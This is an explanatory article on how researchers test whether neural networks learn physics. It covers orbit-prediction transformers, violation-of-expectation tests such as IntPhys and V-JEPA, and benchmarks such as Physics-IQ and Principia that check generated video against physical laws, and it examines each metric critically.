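Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues report an intervention of this kind on their orbit networks. One could take a network with a readable force, replace the relevant activations with those for twice the force, and check the next predicted position. If the path bends twice as sharply towards the star, the network uses the force, but if nothing changes, the force is a by-product like the Taylor terms. The same experiment with the long axis of the ellipse would test the Keplerian reading.

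### Building physics into the training

Peter Chang, who co-wrote the original study, told MIT that once engineers have a metric for something, they become very good at optimising it. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) began that work in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the 7,000 bins and a transformer of 108.5 million parameters, but trained the model on only 100,000 systems, each with one star and one planet, and tested several ways of adding physics to the training.

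In one version, the network was trained to output the planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Angular momentum, which in the simplest case is mass times distance times sideways speed, stays constant along an orbit. The extra output was used only during training, and forecasts still came from ordinary token prediction. Over 128 future steps, the mean squared error in position fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². The first figure is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 1.64, so it depends heavily on chance differences between runs. In a later set of five runs, the extra output helped every time. However, a control that output a non-conserved quantity did worse in only three of the five, so it isn't certain that conservation explains the improvement.

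Another version used positions relative to the star and an extra training goal that linked each body's representation to its next movement. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit and compared the direction of the predicted force with the true one. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random directions, was 0.34 for the plain network and 0.54 for the modified one. Without further fitting, the modified network still scored higher on more elongated orbits (0.51 against 0.31) and when the star's mass was doubled (0.41 against 0.27).

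The cosine of 0.54 improves on a low baseline, but it is still equivalent to a constant error of about 57 degrees. The correct direction is always towards the star, whose position is part of the input, so finding it requires neither the masses nor the inverse-square rule. The figures also come from a single pretraining run, and Internò and colleagues' objection applies here too because the method fine-tunes the whole network.

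A third version added a module that computes each body's movement from its distance to the others. It gave the best ordinary forecasts, with an error of 0.06 AU², down from 0.20 for the relative-coordinate network. But the angular momentum of its forecast orbits, which should stay constant, drifted more than before (0.61 against 0.45 on the paper's scale). So even among networks trained on the same orbits, one that forecasts more accurately can follow physical laws less closely.

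Christou and colleagues also trained networks on images of swinging pendulums. One predicts the features of the next image and decodes the motion from them. The other estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from two images, then applies equations of motion whose energy terms it has learned. For a pendulum with friction, the second network's average error in acceleration was 0.41 rad/s², compared with 10.12 for the first. Its error rose to 2.74 when the rod was longer than any in training. It had learned the form of the equation together with one particular length, and could not detect from two images that the length had changed.

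## Tests of surprise at impossible events

The tests on orbit networks either retrained the network or read quantities from its activations, and the results of both methods could be disputed. Another kind of test shows an unmodified network an impossible event and measures how far the event departs from the network's predictions. Psychologists developed this *violation-of-expectation* method for infants, who can't answer questions but tend to look longer at things they didn't expect. In a classic example described in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022), an object passes behind one pillar and comes out from behind a second without crossing the gap between them. By two and a half months, infants look longer at this than at an object that crosses the gap normally.

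The principles tested are that objects don't appear from nowhere or vanish (*object permanence*), jump from place to place (*continuity*), pass through each other (*solidity*) or change shape on their own (*shape constancy*). These are simpler than the law of gravity because none of them relates one quantity to another. A model could predict that a ball will continue to exist without being able to predict how fast it will fall.

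### Measuring surprise

If a model assigns probabilities to what comes next, its surprise at an outcome x is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x). With logarithms to base 2, an outcome with a probability of 1/2 scores 1, and an outcome with a probability of 1/1,000 scores about 10. Many video models don't give probabilities, so testers use prediction error instead. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, compute it at each time t as

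S_t = ‖predicted frames − actual frames‖₁.

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, either between pixels or between a network's representations of the frames. The surprise for a whole clip is the average or the highest S_t.

Each test item is a pair of clips, one possible and one impossible. The paired score is the model's surprise at the impossible clip minus its surprise at the possible one, and the model is correct on an item if the score is above zero. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

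Prediction error is a good substitute for −log p only if the model is about equally sure of all its predictions. Suppose a ball sits on a ridge and could roll either way. A model that predicts the average of the two paths makes a large error whichever way the ball goes, although both outcomes are possible. Garrido and colleagues saw a similar jump in surprise whenever a new object entered the scene. Comparing two nearly identical clips removes much of this problem, because the same jump occurs in both.

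### Four clips from the same frames

The clips in a pair must not differ in any way that reveals the answer. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) does this for object permanence with a screen that rises, hides the objects and drops again. Each clip begins with one or two objects and ends with one or two, which makes four combinations.

A useless detector might register 3 units of surprise whenever one object is visible and 5 whenever two are, regardless of what came before.

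| Clip | Possible? | Surprise before the screen | Surprise after the screen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object, then one | yes | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Two objects, then two | yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| One object, then two | no | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Two objects, then one | no | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The possible clips and the impossible clips both total 16, so the detector has no advantage. If the tester compares clips with the same beginning, the detector gets one pair right (8 against 6) and one wrong (8 against 10), for an accuracy of 50%. The same holds for any cue that depends on single frames, because the possible and impossible clips contain exactly the same frames.

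A detector that compares only the first and last frames would still pass. Riochet and colleagues therefore included clips with two violations, in which an object appears behind the screen and later disappears, so that the first and last frames match. Human viewers often missed these violations, presumably because they only checked that the number of objects was the same at the end.

Piloto and colleagues made impossible clips by joining the start of one possible clip to the end of another at a frame that both share. Every pair of neighbouring frames in the impossible clips therefore also occurs in a possible one, so a model can detect the violation only if it remembers something from before the join.

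The training clips in IntPhys show only possible events. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) explains that a model trained on impossible clips might learn to recognise them by a shortcut.

### IntPhys, PLATO and InfLevel

Riochet and colleagues trained two networks on 21 hours of physically possible clips. One, which predicted objects' future outlines, got only 7% of the permanence sets wrong when the change happened in plain view, but 52% when it happened behind the screen, which is no better than guessing. People rating single clips had error rates of 18% in plain view and 30% behind the screen. Their error rate for hidden breaks in continuity was 47%, so the test was hard for people too. A later model, in *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020), did better on hidden events but still did poorly on continuity.

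Piloto and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, thought that a model should represent a scene as a set of separate objects, as psychologists believe infants do. Their network, PLATO, gives each object its own code and predicts how the codes will change. It showed clear surprise at violations of all five principles they tested, and needed training equivalent to only 28 hours of visual experience. Comparison networks with one code for the whole scene stayed at chance, even with more capacity. However, PLATO received the outline of every object in every frame, with labels that identified the same object from frame to frame. It didn't have to work out that a ball coming out from behind a pillar was the same ball that had gone behind it, which is a large part of object permanence.

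InfLevel applied the test to real video. In one scene, someone drops an object into a cup with or without a bottom, and the object either stays in or falls through. Weihs and Kembhavi report in *Is AI smarter than an infant?* that the models of the time couldn't reliably tell the plausible clips from the implausible ones. Some often registered less surprise at the implausible event than at the plausible one.

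### V-JEPA

V-JEPA is a video network from Meta that trains by filling in hidden parts of a video. It predicts the codes its own encoder would give those parts rather than their pixels, so the encoder can discard details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves. Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA without further training on IntPhys, on InfLevel and on GRASP, a set of about 4,000 simulated clips. They compared it with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and with two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the language models produce only text, the researchers showed them both clips in a pair and asked which was impossible.

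V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. The other models did only slightly better than untrained networks. Gemini declined to choose in 10–15% of cases, and each refusal counted as an error, which lowered its score.

The results varied a lot between principles. The researchers compared five copies of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks:

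- On IntPhys, it scored 84–86% on permanence, continuity and shape constancy, and the untrained networks scored 51–52%.
- On GRASP, it beat them on permanence, continuity, support, gravity and inertia, but not clearly on colour constancy, solidity or collision.
- On InfLevel, it beat them on permanence (72% against 53%), but not on gravity or solidity.

The InfLevel failures may have little to do with physics. V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it may not be able to use the earlier clip that shows whether the cup has a bottom. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the failures on solidity and collision could come from a low frame rate or too few interactions between objects in the training videos.

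The untrained networks averaged 58% on GRASP's support clips, so some of those clips must contain cues unrelated to physics. A score of 60% on them would be very weak evidence that a model understands physics.

V-JEPA has no built-in notion of an object, yet even a version trained on only 128 hours of distinct video scored above 70% on every IntPhys principle. This counts against the idea that a network needs such a notion to learn these principles. A version trained only on short clips of people handling things scored near chance, so the content of the videos also matters.

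### How the choice of measure changes the result

The human viewers judged clips one at a time, which is harder than judging pairs. On the private IntPhys test set, how V-JEPA compares with people depends on whether the tester uses the highest surprise in a clip or the average. The table gives the error rates for single clips.

| Principle | V-JEPA, highest surprise | V-JEPA, average surprise | People |
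|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 19% | 38% | 24% |
| Shape constancy | 22% | 39% | 26% |
| Continuity | 30% | 37% | 38% |

V-JEPA beats people on all three principles by the first measure but clearly loses on two by the second. There is good reason to prefer the highest value for single clips, because an average also reflects how complicated the scenery is. The average works better for pairs, where the scenery is the same, and V-JEPA's error then falls below 0.3%. But testers who see the results before choosing a measure can pick the one that supports the conclusion they want.

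Garrido and colleagues also chose, for each principle, the number of past frames that gave the best score. They acknowledge that this shows the best performance a model can reach, and that infants aren't told which principle an experiment tests. V-JEPA still beat chance when they kept the number of frames fixed throughout. On IntPhys, they could avoid the choice by taking the lowest surprise over all frame settings, and scores were also high on the much larger private test set.

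### IntPhys 2

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, so the test could no longer separate good models from better ones. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, with 1,416 photorealistic clips, again in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way. In the two possible clips, the ball swerves when the brick is there and rolls straight on when it isn't. The two impossible clips swap these outcomes. Something disappears from view in every scene, often because the camera moves away and comes back.

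| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | its own codes | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | its own codes | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | codes for redrawing the image | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | text | not given | 53.8% | 53.2% |
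| People | – | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Cosmos scored 85% on IntPhys, which complicates the earlier explanation that V-JEPA succeeded because it predicts in a learned representation. Bordes and colleagues group Cosmos with the pixel predictors because its codes are designed to reconstruct the image. The earlier explanation relied on a comparison with only one pixel model.

Most of the main-set scores on IntPhys 2 are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. A model guessing at random would average 50%, but its best score in twelve independent runs on the set's 506 pairs would be expected to be about 53.6%, almost exactly what V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is too high to explain this way. But each model was run only once on the held-out set, where V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, or 97 of 172 pairs, and random guessing would score at least that high about one time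 in twenty.

Permanence was the easiest principle for both models and people. V-JEPA 2 reached 75% on continuity with a moving camera but only 46% on solidity with a fixed one. These subsets are small, and Bordes and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

The human figure is a majority vote of three people, each of whom saw all four clips of a scene, though in random order and one at a time. Even so, the gap is very large. Limited memory is the most likely reason, at least in part. Objects stay hidden for longer than in the older tests, and a network that handles 16 frames at a time must either skip frames or lose the beginning. The moving camera doesn't seem to be the cause, because the predictive models did no better when the camera was still.

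Results from 2026 are somewhat higher. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of several video models, and every model scored between about 55% and 68% on single clips. Because the probes learned from labelled examples, these scores measure what information the networks contain rather than what surprises them, and they aren't directly comparable with the table. The language models in the table date from 2024 and 2025 and have had several successors, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

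### Surprise in video generators

Many video generators can't continue a given clip, so a tester can't compare their prediction with what happens next. In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem for diffusion models, which make videos by removing noise step by step. They add the same noise to a possible and an impossible clip and compare how well the model predicts the noise in each. The model gets the pair wrong if its error on the possible clip is at least as large as its error on the impossible one. The Plausibility Preference Error is the share of pairs the model gets wrong, and guessing would give 50%.

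Yuan and colleagues tested twelve models on twelve kinds of scene, including pendulums, falling drops and shadows. The best, Hunyuan T2V, had an average error of 43.6% and the worst, AnimateDiff, 60.8%. Error also varied widely by scene: the larger Wan 2.1 model was wrong on 13% of the pendulum pairs but 64% of the river pairs. With waving cloth, eight of the twelve models preferred the impossible clip in more than three-quarters of the pairs.

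A model that knew nothing about cloth should be wrong half the time, so an error of 80% suggests that something else about the impossible clips makes their noise easier to predict. The clips in a pair share their camera angle, lighting, textures and object shapes, but unlike those in IntPhys they don't consist of the same frames. Also, the error in predicting noise gives only an upper limit on the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant, so the clip with the lower limit isn't necessarily the more likely one. Still, Yuan and colleagues report that the method's ranking of models agrees well with people's judgements of the physics in the videos those models generate.

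### Where the surprise occurs

A model's surprise at an impossible clip may come from a part of the clip unrelated to the violation. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation becomes visible and measured the prediction error only there. For a small V-JEPA trained on video from cameras worn by young children, this local measure disagreed with the usual one on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%).

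That figure comes from early in training, when the model was right on 44% of pairs by the usual measure and 47% by the local one, so it mostly describes a model that couldn't do the task. By the end of training the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, but they had agreed just as often before training. The results for individual models are more informative. On continuity, another small model trained on children's video scored about 80% by the usual measure but 54% by the local one, which means that much of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. A much larger V-JEPA model scored about 68% by the usual measure and 73% by the local one.

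Xu and Cai also found a pair of clips for which three models, including V-JEPA 2, showed more surprise at the possible event. They suspect this happened because the object kept moving in the possible clip but was absent from the impossible one, and a moving object is harder to predict than an empty floor. In a full set of four clips, this bias would make the model lose a point when a ball vanishes and gain one when a ball appears from nowhere. This would pull the score towards 50%, so the score could understate how well a model has learned object permanence.

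### Rare or impossible

The hardest objection is that surprise measures how unusual an event is, not whether it is impossible. In terms of probabilities, the paired score is log[p(possible)/p(impossible)], and a model passes if the score is positive. A model that gives a rolling ball a 1 in 1,000 chance of reappearing and a 1 in 2,000 chance of vanishing therefore passes, although it treats vanishing as half as likely as reappearing. V-JEPA's margins are small. On the permanence clips in IntPhys, its average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones. The violation takes up only part of each clip, which shrinks the average difference, but these averages are not evidence that the model treats any event as impossible.

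None of the benchmark videos was in V-JEPA's training data, and both clips in an IntPhys pair are equally unlike the videos it trained on, such as cooking tutorials. Familiarity with similar scenes therefore can't explain why the model found one clip more surprising than the other. It must have carried over something general about how objects behave. It is harder to say whether this is a principle or a regularity of ordinary video. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) similarly warns that a benchmark score alone can't fully separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to model change over time.

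Changing the physics of a simulated world would help to show whether a model learns from what it sees or relies on familiar regularities. If balls always pass through walls, a model that learns from what it sees should come to expect this and be surprised when a wall stops a ball, while one that relies on familiar regularities should still be surprised every time a ball gets through. *InfiniteWorld* (2026) varies both the simulated physics and the visual input for this purpose.

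A model that passed such a test might still not be able to do much with its knowledge. Riochet and colleagues pointed out from the start that a system could detect every violation but be unable to answer a simple question about the scene, because it had failed to connect its knowledge of physics with language.

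## Checking generated video against physical laws

Surprise tests use clips that the model didn't make. Testers can also have a video generator make a clip from an opening image and a line of text, then measure whether the objects in it move as physical laws require. If they don't, the model may have the wrong rule of motion, or it may only have failed to draw the scene properly.

### Models trained on moving balls

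In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators from scratch on simulated clips of flat coloured shapes, an approach much like that of the researchers who trained networks on simulated orbits. Each clip showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball thrown sideways and falling. A model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest of the 32-frame clip.

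To score a clip, the team located each ball from its coloured pixels, calculated its velocity from frame to frame, and averaged the difference from the true velocity. This procedure gave an error of 0.010 on the simulator's own clips of constant motion, which is the lower limit for any model.

On new clips with ball speeds and sizes within the training range, the best model for constant motion had an error of 0.012, almost at the floor. When speeds or sizes were outside that range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More training data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model had an out-of-range error of 0.433 after 30,000 clips, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. Larger models did no better, even though the law is only that a ball keeps its speed if nothing pushes it.

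The models were much better at recombining familiar objects. Each clip showed four of eight kinds of object (jars, bars, balls and so on), which makes 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues held back ten for testing, and people marked the generated clips that looked physically implausible. After training on 6 combinations, the largest model produced implausible clips of the held-back combinations 67% of the time. This fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and 10% with 60. The rate for a smaller model trained on all 60 was 24%. Each combination came with 100,000 clips, so adding combinations also added data, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of variety and quantity.

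The share of implausible clips fell from 67% to 10%, but a standard measure of image similarity rose only from 0.943 to 0.951, on a scale where 1 means identical.

### Copying the nearest case

To study the models' errors, Kang and colleagues then trained one model on balls moving at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed between these ranges, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of them. With a narrower gap between the training ranges, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly.

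Another model was trained only on fast balls, some moving right and some moving left. When given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had matched the slow ball to a training clip of a ball moving left. The training clip closest in velocity showed a ball moving right, so if this explanation is correct, the model measured similarity by something other than velocity. A slow ball hardly moves over three frames, which may make its direction easy to mistake.

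In a third experiment, all the balls in the training clips were red and all the squares were blue. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, the model immediately turned it into a square, and it turned red squares into balls. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. Similar tests with other pairs of properties showed that the models preserved colour over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape.

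These results are good evidence of pattern matching, but the models were small, with at most 456 million parameters, and were trained only on simple shapes. Commercial generators are far larger and have learned from much more varied video. The experiment is hard to repeat on them because outsiders rarely know what was in their training data, and so can't tell which speeds or combinations are new to the model. Later tests therefore rely on newly filmed experiments.

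### Physics-IQ

The most widely used of these tests is Physics-IQ, which Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, built from 66 experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. Many are deliberately unusual. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so that only the dominoes before it should fall. The test has five steps:

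1. Film each experiment with three fixed cameras, then repeat it and film it again. This gives 66 × 3 × 2 = 396 clips of eight seconds.
2. Give the model the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of them if it accepts a single image. Most models also get a description of the scene that doesn't reveal the outcome.
3. Have the model generate the next five seconds.
4. Mark the pixels that change from frame to frame in the real and the generated clip. Since the camera is still, these show where something moved.
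5. Compare the marks, and divide the result by the agreement between the two real takes.

Three of the four metrics measure overlap, which is the number of pixels marked in both clips divided by the number marked in either. Suppose a rolling ball marks 1,000 pixels in the real clip and 800 in the generated one, with 600 in common. The overlap is 600/(1,000 + 800 − 600) = 0.5. *Spatial* overlap ignores time, while *spatiotemporal* overlap compares the clips frame by frame, so a ball that takes the right path too late scores well on spatial overlap but badly on spatiotemporal overlap. *Weighted spatial* overlap also accounts for how much movement occurs at each place, which distinguishes a pendulum from a ball that passes once. The fourth metric is the mean squared difference between the clips' pixel values, so it penalises changes such as a ball turning from red to green.

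Two real takes never match exactly, because friction and the push that starts the motion vary slightly. Their spatial overlap averaged 0.678, and the other two overlaps were 0.535 and 0.577. A model that reached these values would score 100. Dividing the overlaps for the generator Runway Gen 3 by these values gives 0.201/0.678, 0.115/0.535 and 0.116/0.577, which average 0.237. Subtracting 0.013 for the extra pixel error gives about 22.5 out of 100, close to the published score of 22.8.

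Motamed and colleagues also measured how realistic the clips looked. They showed the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro a real clip and a generated clip of the same scene and asked which was generated. If a model's clips were perfectly realistic, Gemini's accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance.

| Generator | Physics-IQ score | Gemini picked out the generated clip |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet (several opening frames) | 29.5 | 77.3% |
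| Lumiere (several opening frames) | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's clips were the most realistic but had the lowest physics score of the eight versions tested. Motamed and colleagues conclude that realism and physical understanding are unrelated, since the correlation across the eight was not statistically significant (r = −0.46). But with eight data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in size to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. Sora also tended to cut to another shot or move the camera, against instructions, and the metrics count this as movement across the whole picture. The safer conclusion is that a clip can look real and still show the wrong continuation. For example, when Runway Gen 3 had to continue a clip of a burning match being lowered into a glass of water, a candle appeared from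 nowhere and the match lit it, although each frame looked fine on its own.

### How much of the score is physics?

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the test in *Physics-IQ Verified*. Of the 198 clips used for scoring, 69 had unclear text prompts, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment, such as movement of the apparatus. The team rewrote the prompts, removed the unrelated movement from the reference clips and changed how the score is calculated.

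The original score divides the generated videos' total overlap with real footage across all experiments by the total overlap between two real takes. Suppose two real takes overlap by 0.9 in a simple experiment and by 0.3 in a chaotic one. A model that scores 0.9 on the simple experiment and 0 on the chaotic one gets 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. A model that scores 0 on the simple experiment and 0.3 on the chaotic one gets 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. The new score divides within each experiment before averaging, so both models get 0.5.

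This change did not alter the models' ranking, but the rewritten prompts had a large effect on some of them. Sora 2's original-style score rose from 12.7 to 25.3, mainly because the camera moved less. Wan 2.2, an open model, got worse with the new prompts. On the revised test, xAI's Grok Imagine Video came first with 34.8, followed by HunyuanVideo-1.5 with 33.4 and Wan 2.2 with 32.2. But Wan 2.2 also scored 34.8 with its old prompts, so it is unclear whether it or Grok Imagine Video is better at physics.

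Sora 2's scores also fell over time. With the original prompts, it scored 42.8 in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 the following April. The October figure comes from a single run, but the standard deviation between the April runs was only 0.8, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The service had probably changed. The model seems unlikely to have lost most of its knowledge of physics in two months, and the pixel error rose about eightfold, which is consistent with a moving camera.

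Rädsch and colleagues give 62.6 as the highest score on the original test by mid-2026, more than double the best score of early 2025. It came from a method that uses a second network, a latent world model, to steer a video generator while it produces the clip, so it doesn't measure how well the generator would do alone. The gain is real progress at predicting what the camera will record, but a change of prompt can double a model's score, so we can't attribute the whole gain to a better grasp of physics.

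When a splash or a falling stack could go several ways, comparing a generated video with one recorded outcome also penalizes the generator for showing a different but equally possible one. Dividing the score by the agreement between two real takes corrects for this only on average.

### Relations instead of absolute motion

A tester can instead check the motion against a law directly, but this requires knowing the scale of the scene. A ball dropped from a height h reaches the ground after t = √(2h/g). If a generated ball falls 300 pixels in one second, its motion is correct if 300 pixels represent 4.9 metres. If they represent one metre, the ball is falling far too slowly, unless the clip is in slow motion. A generated video has no true scale or frame rate from which to determine which case applies.

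A tester can check falling motion without knowing the video's scale or playback speed by comparing two balls in the same scene. If one falls from height h and the other from 4h, their fall times are √(2h/g) and √(8h/g), so the second takes exactly twice as long. Drops of 1 and 4 metres take 0.45 and 0.90 seconds, and drops of 10 and 40 centimetres take 0.14 and 0.29 seconds. Slow motion lengthens both times by the same factor, so the ratio remains 1:2, and the tester can measure it by counting frames.

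Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to eight phenomena in *Principia*. They filmed 401 scenes, each with a pair of objects, and edited the backgrounds of some to make 529 opening images. For example, two blocks of different mass should reach the bottom of identical ramps together. A hollow cylinder should roll down more slowly than a solid one of the same mass and radius. The ratio of two pendulums' periods should be √(l₁/l₂), where l₁ and l₂ are their lengths.

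For most phenomena, the score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂|/(|F₁| + |F₂|),

where F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that the law makes equal. For the falling balls, these are h₁/h₂ and (t₁/t₂)². If the times in a generated clip are in the ratio 1:1.5 instead of 1:2, then F₁ = 0.25, F₂ = 0.44 and S = 0.72. For projectiles and collisions, the score is just the share of scenes in which the correct object travels farther.

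| Generator | Gravity | Friction | Rolling cylinders | Collisions | Pendulum | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Omni (Google) | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B (Nvidia) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
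| Cosmos-2.5-2B (Nvidia) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common test of visual quality. A generator can therefore produce good-looking video that breaks simple physical laws, as the Physics-IQ results also showed.

The scores are harder to compare across phenomena, because a generator that ignores the law doesn't get the same score in every test. Suppose a generator always moves both objects in the same way. Balls dropped from h and 4h then land together, and S is 0.4. A generator in which things fall at constant speed also gets 0.4. In the friction test, the generator that moves both objects alike scores a perfect 1, because the blocks should arrive together. For a solid cylinder and a thin hollow one, the times should be in the ratio 0.87:1, but simultaneous arrival still scores 0.93. Omni's and Wan2.2-14B's best scores are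 in the friction and cylinder tests, so they may show only a tendency to move similar objects alike.

Some of the lowest scores are also hard to explain by a wrong law. If a generator pushed the blocks random distances in the collision test, the correct one would still go farther about half the time, so scores between 0 and 0.07 suggest that most of these clips contained no usable collision. The smaller Cosmos model scored 0.08 for friction. Arrival times alone could produce that score only if one block typically took about 25 times as long as the other, so in many clips a block probably never arrived. Thozhiyoor and colleagues say they removed clips without basic, qualitatively correct motion before scoring, but these numbers suggest that some such failures still counted.

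Thozhiyoor and colleagues also say that larger networks are no more physically consistent, much as Kang and colleagues found for speeds outside the training range. But the results from Thozhiyoor and colleagues are more mixed. The larger Cosmos model scored only slightly higher than the smaller one (0.20 against 0.15), while the larger Wan2.2 model scored twice as high as the smaller one and did better on seven of the eight phenomena. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the two models in a family may differ in other ways, but they don't support the view that increasing model size no longer helps.

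### Asking for the law as well as the motion

Principia measures only the final motion. *Apple-π* (2026) tries to find where a model goes wrong by splitting the task into perceiving the scene, choosing the law and producing the motion. It uses 400 videos of mechanics experiments, of which 243 are simulated, 121 filmed in a laboratory and 36 taken from YouTube. Labels drawn on the opening image give the relevant quantities.

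Suppose the image shows a ball 20 metres above the ground, with labels for its mass, its height and g = 9.8 m/s². The model must complete five tasks, answering each with a video. First, it reproduces the labels on a white background. Second, it isolates the ball by fading out everything else. Third, it chooses h = ½gt² from four formulas and writes it out with the numbers filled in. Fourth, it draws the ball one second into the fall, 4.9 metres lower, with an arrow marked 9.8 m/s. Fifth, it generates the whole fall. The results for three of the generators were as follows.

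| Task | Wan2.2 | HunyuanVideo-1.5 | VBVR-Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the labels | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.923 |
| Isolate the objects | 0.257 | 0.292 | 0.502 |
| Choose and write out the law | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Draw the scene at a given moment | 0.275 | 0.180 | 0.239 |
| Generate the whole motion | 0.149 | 0.155 | 0.201 |
| Average | 0.267 | 0.177 | 0.373 |

Seedance 2.0, the best of the five video generators, averaged 0.473. *Apple-π* reports that the other six models, which combine image understanding and generation, did better. But they produced only still images. For the last task, they drew a series of separate moments instead of a video.

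Two of the five tasks involve no physics, so the average score is a poor measure of how well a model's videos follow physical laws. VBVR-Wan2.2 scores much higher than Wan2.2 overall, but nearly all of its lead comes from copying labels and isolating objects.

The near-zero scores for choosing the law are also suspicious, because random guessing would select the correct formula a quarter of the time. VBVR-Wan2.2 could preserve text already in the picture, but for this task it had to write new text, with the formula and the numbers in the right places. The low scores probably reflect video generators' difficulty with writing equations rather than an inability to choose the right law.

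### Who judges the video?

Many tests use a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images or video, for at least part of the scoring. This is inexpensive, and it works for scenes in which no program can track the objects. To check how well such models detect violations, Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four of them filmed and simulated clips, some of which broke the physical law being tested, and asked the models to pass or fail each clip.

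Gemini 3 Flash was right 66% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 67%). The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55%, and two Qwen models scored 50% and 54%. Gemini 3 Flash did best on springs, at about 90%, and worst on rolling cylinders, at 47%. In the spring test, the judge checks whether a heavier weight stretches a spring in proportion, which it can see in a single frame. The cylinder test depends on a small difference in arrival times, so the judges may mainly be weak at timing events.

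*Apple-π* uses Gemini 3 Flash as its judge, mostly to check content and layout, such as whether a frame contains the right formula. A program compares the generated trajectories with those the law predicts. The test would be much less trustworthy if it relied on the model to judge the motion itself, because noticing that a block slides too slowly is a different skill from checking a formula.

In *Physion-Eval* (2026), ordinary viewers readily spotted physical glitches in videos from leading generators, while the best model judges largely missed them. Experts then wrote 10,990 annotations that record when a glitch occurs, what type it is and why it is wrong. These annotations are more useful than a single rating because other researchers can look at the moment in question and disagree.

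Annotators also need to know exactly what they are judging. A clip of a ball bouncing correctly on grass breaks no physical law, even if the prompt asked for ice, so *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) instructs its annotators to judge the physics separately from the match with the prompt. In *PhyGround* (2026), people rate each clip from 1 to 5 on every law that applies to it, usually two to four laws per clip.

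Human judgement also has limits. Thozhiyoor and colleagues show a generated block whose slide down a ramp looks plausible until a second block fails to arrive at the same time, as it should. Although most people would notice a ball that hangs in the air, few would notice a pendulum that swings 10% too slowly, and only measurement can reliably detect errors of that size.

### Bad drawing or a missing law

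Kang and colleagues describe a physically correct video with two equations:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + δF(zₜ)

Iₜ = R(zₜ)

Here z is the state of the scene, F is the law by which it changes, and δ is the time between frames. R turns the state into an image I. A generator need not work in these two separate steps, but the equations show that the error in a bad clip may be in either the law F or the rendering R.

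Some tests don't try to separate errors in an object's shape from errors in its motion. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks each clip for violations of five laws, and counts any irregular deformation of an object as a violation of the conservation of mass. That makes sense for judging whether a robot could rely on the video. But such a violation is weak evidence about what the model has learned, because a ball could wobble like jelly while its centre falls exactly as gravity requires.

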